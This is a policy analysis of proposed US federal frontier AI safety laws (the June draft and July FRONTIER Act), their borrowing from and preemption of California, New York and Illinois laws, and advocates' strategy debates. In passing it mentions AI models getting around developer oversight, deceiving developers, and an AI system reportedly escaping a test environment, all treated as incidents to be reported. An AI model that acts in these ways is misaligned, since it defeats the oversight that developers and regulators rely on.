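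The draft would have required large developers to undergo a review every six months by an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. Besides checking whether a company had kept its promises, as the Illinois auditor does, the federal auditor would have judged whether those promises were good enough. A company's precautions would have been acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows how to calculate this precisely, so the results would have depended heavily on the methods the department approved when it licensed an auditor.

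The draft protected licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work, since the damages from one disaster could bankrupt them. But it would also have removed a reason for auditors to be careful. The department would have had to keep them careful instead, by revoking the license of any auditor whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

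The draft would have let the Commerce Department write detailed rules, including minimum standards for the documents companies publish. Those standards could have dealt with vague frameworks such as xAI's, which California has no realistic way to improve. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for three years for the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

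### What the draft copied from SB 53

Bullock found that the draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. Both texts require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Each lists ten subjects the framework must cover, in nearly the same order. The lists begin with national and international standards and end with the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model could get around the company's oversight.

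The rules for reports on new models match just as closely. Under both, a developer must give the public a way to contact it and state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company that redacts part of a document must explain why and keep the redacted text for five years. The draft also used California's deadlines for incident reports.

The federal adaptation of SB 53's list may have weakened it. SB 53 has a separate item on the safeguards that a company applies once it finds a dangerous ability. The federal list has no such item, yet it later directs the company to review "such mitigation", a phrase that can refer only to a general mention of risk mitigation. The July bill has the same gap. Regulations could fill it, but the omission is odd in a document whose main purpose is to describe safeguards.

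In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, identifies several deliberate changes from the state laws. The draft would have required developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws count those events only after death or injury. It left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, and it allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation.

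The federal draft combined annual audits with licensing for auditors, and both ideas had precedents in the states. Illinois legislators had already passed the first requirement for annual audits. The Forum reports that early versions of a Virginia bill would have created a similar licensing system, though the version enacted in 2026 only ordered a study of one.

CSIS found that states had tried a range of approaches, but that only the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had become law. It suggested that these experiments could provide a blueprint for a federal framework. Obernolte and Trahan used them in roughly that way, taking the parts that had survived industry opposition in three states and adding federal powers that no state had.

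### What the draft would have taken from the states

The draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It exempted general laws, the common law and rules on what happens once a model is in use. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized" and the bar would also cover a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The draft would have let state attorneys general sue companies under the federal law and sign up to receive the federal reports.

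Bullock thought courts would read the bar more broadly than its supporters expected. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not ban the sale of certain meat as a way to control how slaughterhouses operated, because federal law kept states from regulating those operations. By the same reasoning, a state could not regulate training by calling its law a rule on sales or use. Bullock expected the draft to displace parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's new AI law. He was less sure about state laws on children's chatbots, some of which companies can follow only by changing how they train a model.

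The dates in the draft favored companies too. If it had become law on July 1, 2026, states would have immediately lost their power over model development. The federal system for reporting incidents would have opened by late December, and companies would have owed their first federal frameworks and audits by July 1, 2027. Both the federal duties and the bar on state law would have expired on July 1, 2029. States would have given up three years of regulation in return for two years of federal frameworks, and SB 53, already in force, would have lapsed a year before the first of those frameworks was due.

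### How the July bill moved closer to New York and Illinois

The sponsors revised the safety provisions for seven weeks and introduced them as a separate bill, leaving out the sections on schools and layoffs. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies into three tiers, mostly by how much they spend. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish reports on new models and report incidents. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years must publish a framework. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period must hire a licensed auditor to judge their precautions.

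The federal bill would require a framework from a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years, although no state does. This partly answers the complaint of Newsom's expert group that a revenue test can miss risky small firms. California would require a framework from a profitable software company that trained one frontier model for $300 million, but the federal bill would not unless the company's total AI spending reached $1 billion.

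| | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Report after death or injury | Report in every case | Report in every case |
| Model deceives its developer | Report | Not listed | Report |
| Outside check on whether a company follows its framework | Every year, in Illinois | Every six months | Every year |
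| Outside judgment on whether precautions are adequate | None | Every six months, for large developers | At least every six months, for the largest tier |
| Statement of owners | New York and Illinois | None | Every year |
| Government power to stop a model | None | None | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois | For reports of federal violations | None |

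Most of the changes to the reporting and audit rules brought the federal text closer to the stricter state laws. The July bill's annual audit closely follows the Illinois one and repeats its requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit." The 72-hour deadline and the yearly statement of owners also come from laws that New York and Illinois passed after SB 53.

The new bill dropped the whistleblower section. The section had been weak because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal AI law, and Bullock thought existing state protections already covered them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the new bill gave employees no way to report violations. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, because the bill overrides state rules on reports by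 developers but does not mention reports by employees.

### A federal power to stop a model

The most important addition, which has no counterpart in any state law, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

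A provisional order could last at most 45 days. The secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order only after finding again that the danger was imminent. The company could then challenge the final order in the federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

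This section appears to respond to an order the Trump administration issued on June 12, eight days after the sponsors released their draft. The order used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so in practice it had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticized the government for using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

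The July bill would therefore limit the government as well as strengthen it. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure. An administration might avoid this limit by citing a different danger, such as espionage. But a company that received an order would at least know which court to go to and how long the order could last.

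### The narrower bar on state law

The July bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the sponsors aimed this override at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill expressly preserves general state laws, state laws that protect minors and state rules on how businesses use AI. It would probably leave much more of the Texas and Colorado laws in place than the June draft would, but the override has no expiry date.

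The bill's wording leaves unclear which state duties it would block. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. A state might argue that a duty already in its statutes is not new, or that repeating a federal duty adds nothing new. The summary's list of laws suggests otherwise, but a court would start with the bill's text.

The bar on state rules also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a small laboratory trained a specialized biology model far below that threshold, California could not require it to disclose whether the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and the bill would not require it either. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored small, specialized models, and the July bill would prevent any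 state from filling that gap with a disclosure rule.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. Like SB 1047's cost threshold, it could therefore miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, and only Congress could correct it. The criticism in the post's title is also fair, because the bill assigns most of the work to a new under secretary for AI security, a position it creates in a definition. The sponsors' summary lists no funding comparable to the $100 million a year in the June draft.

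### Trahan's November revisions and a second proposal

On November 19, just over two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act. They would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one and let officials order a company to correct its safety practices. The June draft let an auditor recommend improvements, but Bullock found no clear power in it to make a company adopt them. The emergency orders added in July apply only when a catastrophe is imminent, so officials could not use them against a company whose precautions were merely poor.

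Letting stronger state laws stand would make the federal requirements a minimum instead of a maximum. The change might affect future laws more than current ones, because the July bill already matches or exceeds most of what the three states require. New York could still write tougher regulations, and another state could forbid the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. The revision would make a federal law much less attractive to companies, which would have to accept licensed auditors and federal orders without any assurance that states would stop adding requirements.

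Three other House members, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, have outlined a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It has no legal text yet to compare with the state laws. The White House stopped a copy of SB 53 in Utah in February, and Maloy's involvement suggests that this objection has not kept the state's Republicans away from the subject.

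### The case that state laws forced Congress to act

The borrowed text is strong evidence that the state laws shaped the federal bills, but weaker evidence that they prompted Congress to draft them, because members who decided to regulate AI for some other reason would also have looked for language that had already passed somewhere. Several supporters did trace the bill to the states. In Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now said the bill built on work in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere.

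The sponsors presented federal legislation partly as a response to state laws, and the clause overriding those laws would have had little purpose without them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan listed the need for uniform rules and preemption among their motives in a newspaper article released with the June draft. Their July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), described the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork."

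Obernolte's history supports the same explanation. He had backed the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Obernolte, a Republican, ended up supporting federal audits because he needed something to offer in return. In that sense, the state laws gave advocates bargaining power, and the defeat of the moratorium increased it.

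### The case that events did it

Obernolte's search for a Democratic partner also shows the limits of that argument. SB 53 and the RAISE Act had both been enacted by the end of 2025, and they did not bring him one. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had motivated her to support the bill. Advocates were attacking her for overriding state laws, so she had reason to cite a threat to national security rather than companies' complaints about paperwork. But the timing fits her explanation, since Mythos appeared in April and the draft followed in June.

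The Trump administration changed direction at the same time, without prompting from state law. Days before the June draft appeared, the president signed an order putting the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary tests of new models' hacking abilities before release. Some officials considered requiring government approval, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Neither the order nor the approval idea included the frameworks or incident reports found in state law. This suggests that alarm about Mythos led Washington to act, and that the state laws helped determine what kind of bill Congress drafted.

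The other events came too late to explain the first draft, but they may have affected the July bill. The Fable 5 order preceded the bill's emergency powers, and the Hugging Face break-in became public as the sponsors were finishing the text. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week", and said such incidents should not be kept secret. Unlike SB 53, the July bill would probably have required a report of the break-in, because it covers any loss of control over a frontier model.

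The midterm elections may help explain why Trahan, whose party was about to take control of both houses, proposed in November to keep stronger state laws. The elections came too late to have caused the bills that members wrote in June and July.

### How this compares with cars, food and privacy

With earlier technologies, fear of state law was among the strongest influences on whether companies wanted federal rules. That fear seems weaker with AI because the three state frontier laws largely match. Companies did want a single federal rule, but the June draft still drew opposition from industry groups as well as labor and civil society organizations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, which supported the general effort, told Roll Call that the audit rules were too aggressive. Industry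 groups would probably have objected less to the bill's terms if companies had been desperate to escape state law.

The closest precedent for the July bill may be the 1990 law on nutrition labels, which also paired a demanding federal rule with enforcement by state officials. Mythos and the break-in, like the Surgeon General's 1988 report on diet, may have made the danger harder for opponents to dismiss. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but legislators no longer had to rely on predictions to argue that powerful models could break into computer systems.

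So far, each bill goes beyond the state laws in important ways, unlike the weak national rule that replaced Vermont's food labels. That could change during negotiations, because the version that attracts enough votes may keep the limit on states but drop some of the audits. Congress could also pass nothing, as with consumer privacy.

The states supplied most of the text and gave Republicans who wanted uniform rules a reason to accept new federal duties, but this evidence doesn't show that they forced Congress to act. Mythos appears to have brought in the Democrat whom Obernolte needed, and without it the state laws might have led only to another attempt at preemption. If the states had passed no laws, Congress might have responded to the model with a narrower bill on hacking and national security.

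### What a Democratic Congress changes

The FRONTIER Act will expire if this Congress ends without passing it, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They will lead the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes, so they can block any limit on state law that they dislike. The three state laws are therefore safer from Congress than they were in 2025, although lawsuits and pressure from federal agencies can continue.

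House Democrats have not agreed on an alternative to the June draft. Their Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it on the day of its release, writing in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Some commission members may want a stronger bill or one that also protects workers and children. Conservative Republicans object to preemption, which Chip Roy of Texas called a non-starter, the Washington Examiner reported.

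Congress could act on part of the subject without settling that dispute. In June the House Science Committee (2026) had its own text for a federal AI center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A bill that gave such a center funding and technical staff would not need to override any state law. Bullock considers federal expertise one of the most urgent needs, because the government cannot build it in the days or months after a crisis begins.

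Any statute, including one that only creates an office or provides money, needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If Democrats hold the 56 Senate seats that Hashim estimated, they would need 11 Republicans to override one there. In June the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its order on Fable 5 eight days later was stricter than anything in the House draft, so its position may depend on who would hold the power and which companies it would affect.

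Even if the president signed the July bill, it might not be enforced. The bill gives the emergency powers to the commerce secretary, who would also appoint the under secretary in charge of the audits. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If Lutnick did little, state attorneys general could still sue companies that failed to publish frameworks or report incidents, but they could not license an auditor or stop a dangerous model. Democratic committee chairs could question Lutnick in public and demand documents without the president's approval.

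## Whether advocates should trade state laws for a federal standard

Scott Wiener and Nathan Calvin said in 2024 that they would welcome a strong federal law in place of California's. Since the fall of 2025, people who share their fears about AI have argued about how much state law to give up in exchange for a strong federal law, and how soon.

### Ball's offer

Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, proposed the first detailed trade on October 2, 2025, three days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. His plan, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would have required companies that spent heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Companies with widely used language models would also have had to publish a specification of the models' intended behavior, including any changes for children.

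In return, for three years states could not have enacted laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. A state could still have regulated how its therapists or schools use AI, and general laws on fraud or civil rights would have applied as before. The federal duties would have stayed in force after the three years ended.

The plan would have applied something like SB 53 nationwide, but its ban on new disclosure laws would have kept other states from improving on it. People working on discrimination or mental health would also have lost state powers without getting a federal rule on their subject.

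### Leicht's case for a quick deal

A week later, Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, urged safety groups to negotiate before the 2026 midterms. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought their bargaining power was about to shrink even as the public grew more worried about AI.

Leicht started from voters' concerns, which in 2025 were jobs and children's safety, and hardly at all frontier models. The groups that campaign on those subjects had joined the fight against the moratorium because it threatened everyone's laws. Leicht thought they had no similar reason to support a rule on catastrophic risk, because a union, for example, could always find a bill that dealt only with jobs. He expected safety groups to end up adding clauses to other people's bills, and legislators to cut those clauses whenever they needed one more vote.

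Industry money would make this worse. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, had announced $100 million. Leicht imagined the network calling congressional offices to remind them of that sum and list the groups they should avoid. Few offices would risk an expensive race over an issue voters rarely raised, though they would keep meeting unions and parents. Other advocates might then stop inviting safety groups to their own meetings. Donors who favored regulation could help some candidates but not protect everyone.

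The industry's allies had a reason to hurry too, because a wider backlash would weaken them, so Leicht thought both sides should settle while they still dominated the subject. He thought Ball's disclosure rules offered too little in exchange for overriding state laws, since SB 53 already existed and seemed in little danger. At a minimum, he wanted light testing of models before release or basic rules for each company as a whole. The federal safety rules would be narrow and strong, and the deal would override state laws on frontier safety and some other subjects.

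Leicht wanted the early talks to be private. He suggested that groups with close ties to the broader coalition could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. He admitted that these groups would lose some goodwill. The tactic would also have made it hard to answer Transformer's later warning that a deal would confirm the view that safety advocates are conniving.

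### Bullock's case for going one subject at a time

In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, also favored trading some state law for federal rules, but only through narrow trades. He accepted that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, but he objected to fixing the boundary between state and federal power before anyone knows what a technology will do.

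Bullock used electricity as an example. Homes began to get electric power in the 1880s. Cities regulated the industry until states began to take over in 1907, and Congress left interstate sales alone until 1935. States and cities still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity at the start, he wrote, federal officials would have ended up doing that work. Fu and Phillips-Robins had reached a similar conclusion in their own history of preemption.

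Bullock drew four rules from this record. An override should be no wider than the federal policy that comes with it. It should cover narrow kinds of state law that Congress already understands. If Congress wants no regulation in some area, it should decide that deliberately. The arrangement should also leave room for revision. He warned that once Congress had removed state power, it would feel less pressure to write federal rules.

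Bullock praised Ball for identifying the affected state laws more precisely than anyone else had, but found the mental health category much too broad. He also thought three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two. He took no position on whether the trade as a whole was worth making.

In 2026 Bullock added the political argument that states had passed frontier safety laws far more easily than Congress, so a federal law that stopped states from passing more might preserve the rules of 2026 while models became much more capable. He expected states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been unrealistic in 2026. His claim about how easily states act fits the record, since three states enacted such laws within ten months and Congress enacted none.

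He acknowledged that under his approach, some bad state laws would take effect while Congress moved slowly from one subject to the next. He thought those laws would strengthen the case for overriding them, as Colorado's 2024 law had done before it took effect.

### How advocates received the June draft

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act gave this debate a specific text. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan called many of the state efforts serious work but said that AI's risks cross state lines. They argued that a bipartisan framework would survive changes in Congress and the White House.

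Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft's override of state law a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call. He said it turned a floor into a federal ceiling while the technology was changing quickly. That week, his group had begun running ads against Trahan's position in her own state, Massachusetts.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and its support from both parties, but he also opposed its override of state laws. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." His position left room for a deal on better terms. In August one of the Alliance's policy managers urged Congress to act in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

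Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet introduced, but said enacting it as written would do more harm than good. He was impressed by the federal half, and credited Leicht with one of the main arguments for it, that the government urgently needs to build its own expertise. When the House Democrats' AI commission dismissed the draft as inadequate, he asked which existing bill would do better.

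He objected to the other half for two reasons. The draft would have overridden some state laws on children's safety without setting a federal rule on the subject, which he thought made no political sense. He also feared that it would lock in an inadequate framework "indefinitely." That word is too strong, because the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

### What the allies stood to lose

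The groups that helped defeat the 2025 moratorium had more to lose from the draft than the safety groups did. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reported on a letter opposing the draft from more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, in 42 states. The laws they expected to lose included rules on training models with copyrighted work, discrimination against workers and home buyers, and consumer privacy.

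The lawmakers also wrote that the draft offered no federal framework to replace the state protections. They were wrong about frontier safety, where the draft went further than any state, but their complaint was much stronger on copyright and discrimination. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that leaving out civil rights would put people at risk of losing jobs, housing and health care because of faulty systems.

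The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan saw the losses as much smaller. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it said the draft would preserve general laws on civil rights, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material. Apart from the three frontier safety laws, the only state rules it listed as preempted were California's on training data and watermarks. It criticized the training-data law for covering start-ups as well as large companies, and pointed to voluntary federal standards as a substitute for the watermark rules. Artists who had campaigned for SB 1047 might reasonably have seen the loss of both as a poor reward for their support.

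The allies and Trahan's office disagreed largely about how courts would read one phrase, and clearer text could have settled much of that dispute. It would not have resolved the allies' other complaint. A bill about catastrophic risk does nothing for people whose main worry is biased hiring, so they have little reason to give up anything for it.

### Whether waiting weakened the advocates

Leicht was mostly right about voters. Few named AI as their main concern in the November 2026 elections, and the AI issues campaigns talked about most were data centers, jobs and children. He had not mentioned data centers, but their prominence fits his claim that everyday concerns would crowd out frontier safety.

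Leicht was less accurate about Congress. In 2025 he had written that neither a warning event nor a popular movement would be enough to raise frontier safety. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began discussing federal approval of new models. Leicht had also expected legislators to strip frontier safety clauses out of larger bills. In July, Obernolte and Trahan instead introduced the safety rules as a separate bill.

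The safety groups kept their access to Congress despite industry money. Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, who lost, but the attack also brought him attention and money. Meanwhile, the sponsors of the federal bill kept consulting the safety groups, and Calvin said the sponsors took feedback seriously.

By September, talks in the Senate had gone further still. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. The government would also be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge a block in court. Cruz had led the Senate's attempt to pass the 2025 moratorium. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should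 run the safety tests.

| Date | Proposal | What safety groups would get | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ball's plan | Published safety plans and model specifications | New laws on developers in four areas, for three years |
| March 2026 | White House framework | No comparable duties | Laws on AI development, and others that impose undue burdens |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors | Laws on the development of models, for three years |
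| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Much the same, plus emergency power to stop a model | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| September 2026 | Senate talks | A duty of care and power to block a release | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revisions | Power to order a company to fix poor safety practices | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

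The federal offers improved over time, and the White House framework was the one clear exception. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer worried about catastrophic risk, welcomed the framework's protections for free speech but rejected it because it would override the most important state laws and replace them with "essentially nothing." By July the federal bill exceeded the minimum Leicht had set nine months earlier, and it would override less state law than he had told advocates to accept.

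Ball's plan would also have had a drawback that was hard to see in 2025. If Congress had passed it that fall, it would probably have blocked the publication rules in New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It might also have blocked the Illinois audits, since they end in a published report. The House bill later copied those audits. By refusing an early deal, advocates left states free to develop ideas that the advocates later used in Washington.

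Waiting is still not a safe strategy in general. The advocates benefited from an alarming new model that nobody could have counted on. They also have no federal law yet, while a deal in 2025 might have given them modest national rules by now. Leicht's warning may still prove right if the new Congress combines frontier safety with children's use of chatbots, jobs and electricity prices in one bill and then cuts provisions to win votes.

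### One-to-one replacement

Bullock described an exchange that he thought most of the safety community could accept. Congress would replace state catastrophic-risk laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. State laws on hiring, deepfakes or children's chatbots would stay in place because the federal law would not cover them. He called this one-to-one preemption, and predicted that child safety groups, too, would stop opposing a bill that clearly worked this way.

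The June draft came close to this on its sponsors' reading, but not on Bullock's, because it overrode state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. No existing federal statute uses the words "specifically regulating" for this purpose, so no court has settled what they mean. Bullock compared them with two phrases that courts know better:

- "Relating to" is very broad. It reaches any state law with a connection to the subject.
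- "Expressly regulates," which Congress used in its 2003 law on junk email, is narrow. It reaches a state law only if the law's own text names the forbidden subject and regulates it.

He placed the draft's wording between the two and expected judges to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text.

If a state forbade companion chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, the law would survive under the narrow phrase because it mentions only chatbots offered to the public. But a company might be able to obey it only by training the model differently, and the draft counts training as "development." A judge who looked at the practical effect could strike the law down, even though Congress had provided no federal rule on the subject. The draft's exemption for rules about what happens after a model's release might save the law, but parents' groups would have had to wait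 for a court to decide.

Readers already disagreed about which state laws the clause would override. The Washington Examiner said the draft would not override a group of laws that included the Illinois frontier safety law, but Trahan's office listed that law among those the draft would federalize. The White House framework was also unclear. Just Security noted that the framework's phrase "undue burden" has no established meaning in preemption law, so courts would have had to work out what it covered.

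The July bill dropped "specifically regulating" and named the three areas instead. Rep. Lori Trahan collected responses to the bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Calvin called it a step in the right direction, and Leicht said it was "actually worth going for." Trahan is a sponsor, and her collection contained only praise and mild reservations, so it was not a fair sample. But it shows that Bullock and Leicht, who had disagreed about Ball's kind of deal, could support the same bill once the override was narrow.

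One-to-one replacement offers the other side less, because very few state AI bills are about frontier safety. An exchange limited to that subject would leave companies facing nearly all the others. The largest developers might still want it, but a start-up that sells hiring software would gain almost nothing. This limited appeal is why Leicht thought the override had to cover more than frontier safety, and it remains the main obstacle to a deal that the safety groups' allies could also accept.

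### When state laws should lapse

Even a fair trade of state laws for a federal standard can fail if the state rules end before the federal ones begin. Congress can override state law with one sentence, but officials need years to build an inspection system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified this gap as the real hazard in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which relied on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist.

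Carson made the same complaint about the July bill, saying in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that the override would take effect at once while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to write its licensing rules. Auditors would then have to apply, hire specialists and gain access to companies' records.

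No state currently requires outside reviewers to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, so a slow start to federal reviews would not make companies less accountable than they are now. But states would lose the power to create their own reviews even though the federal ones had not yet begun. A delay in the federal rules on frameworks or incident reports would do more immediate damage, because California already enforces its own.

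The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, proposed that no state law should lapse until its federal replacement is ready. Companies would wait longer for uniform rules but would otherwise lose little. They would also have a reason to help the Commerce Department finish its work, since they would have to follow the state laws until it did.

Carson also objected that the July override has no end date. The June draft had one, which Trahan's office had defended as a way to force Congress to return to the subject, but the federal duties would have expired at the same time. Ball's plan was better because it let only the limits on states expire. A bill that combined the July text's narrow override, limited to two years as Bullock suggested, with permanent federal duties would largely address the fear of locking in the rules of 2026. Companies would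 still get a period of uniform rules, which they would not get under Trahan's November revisions because stronger state laws would stand from the beginning.
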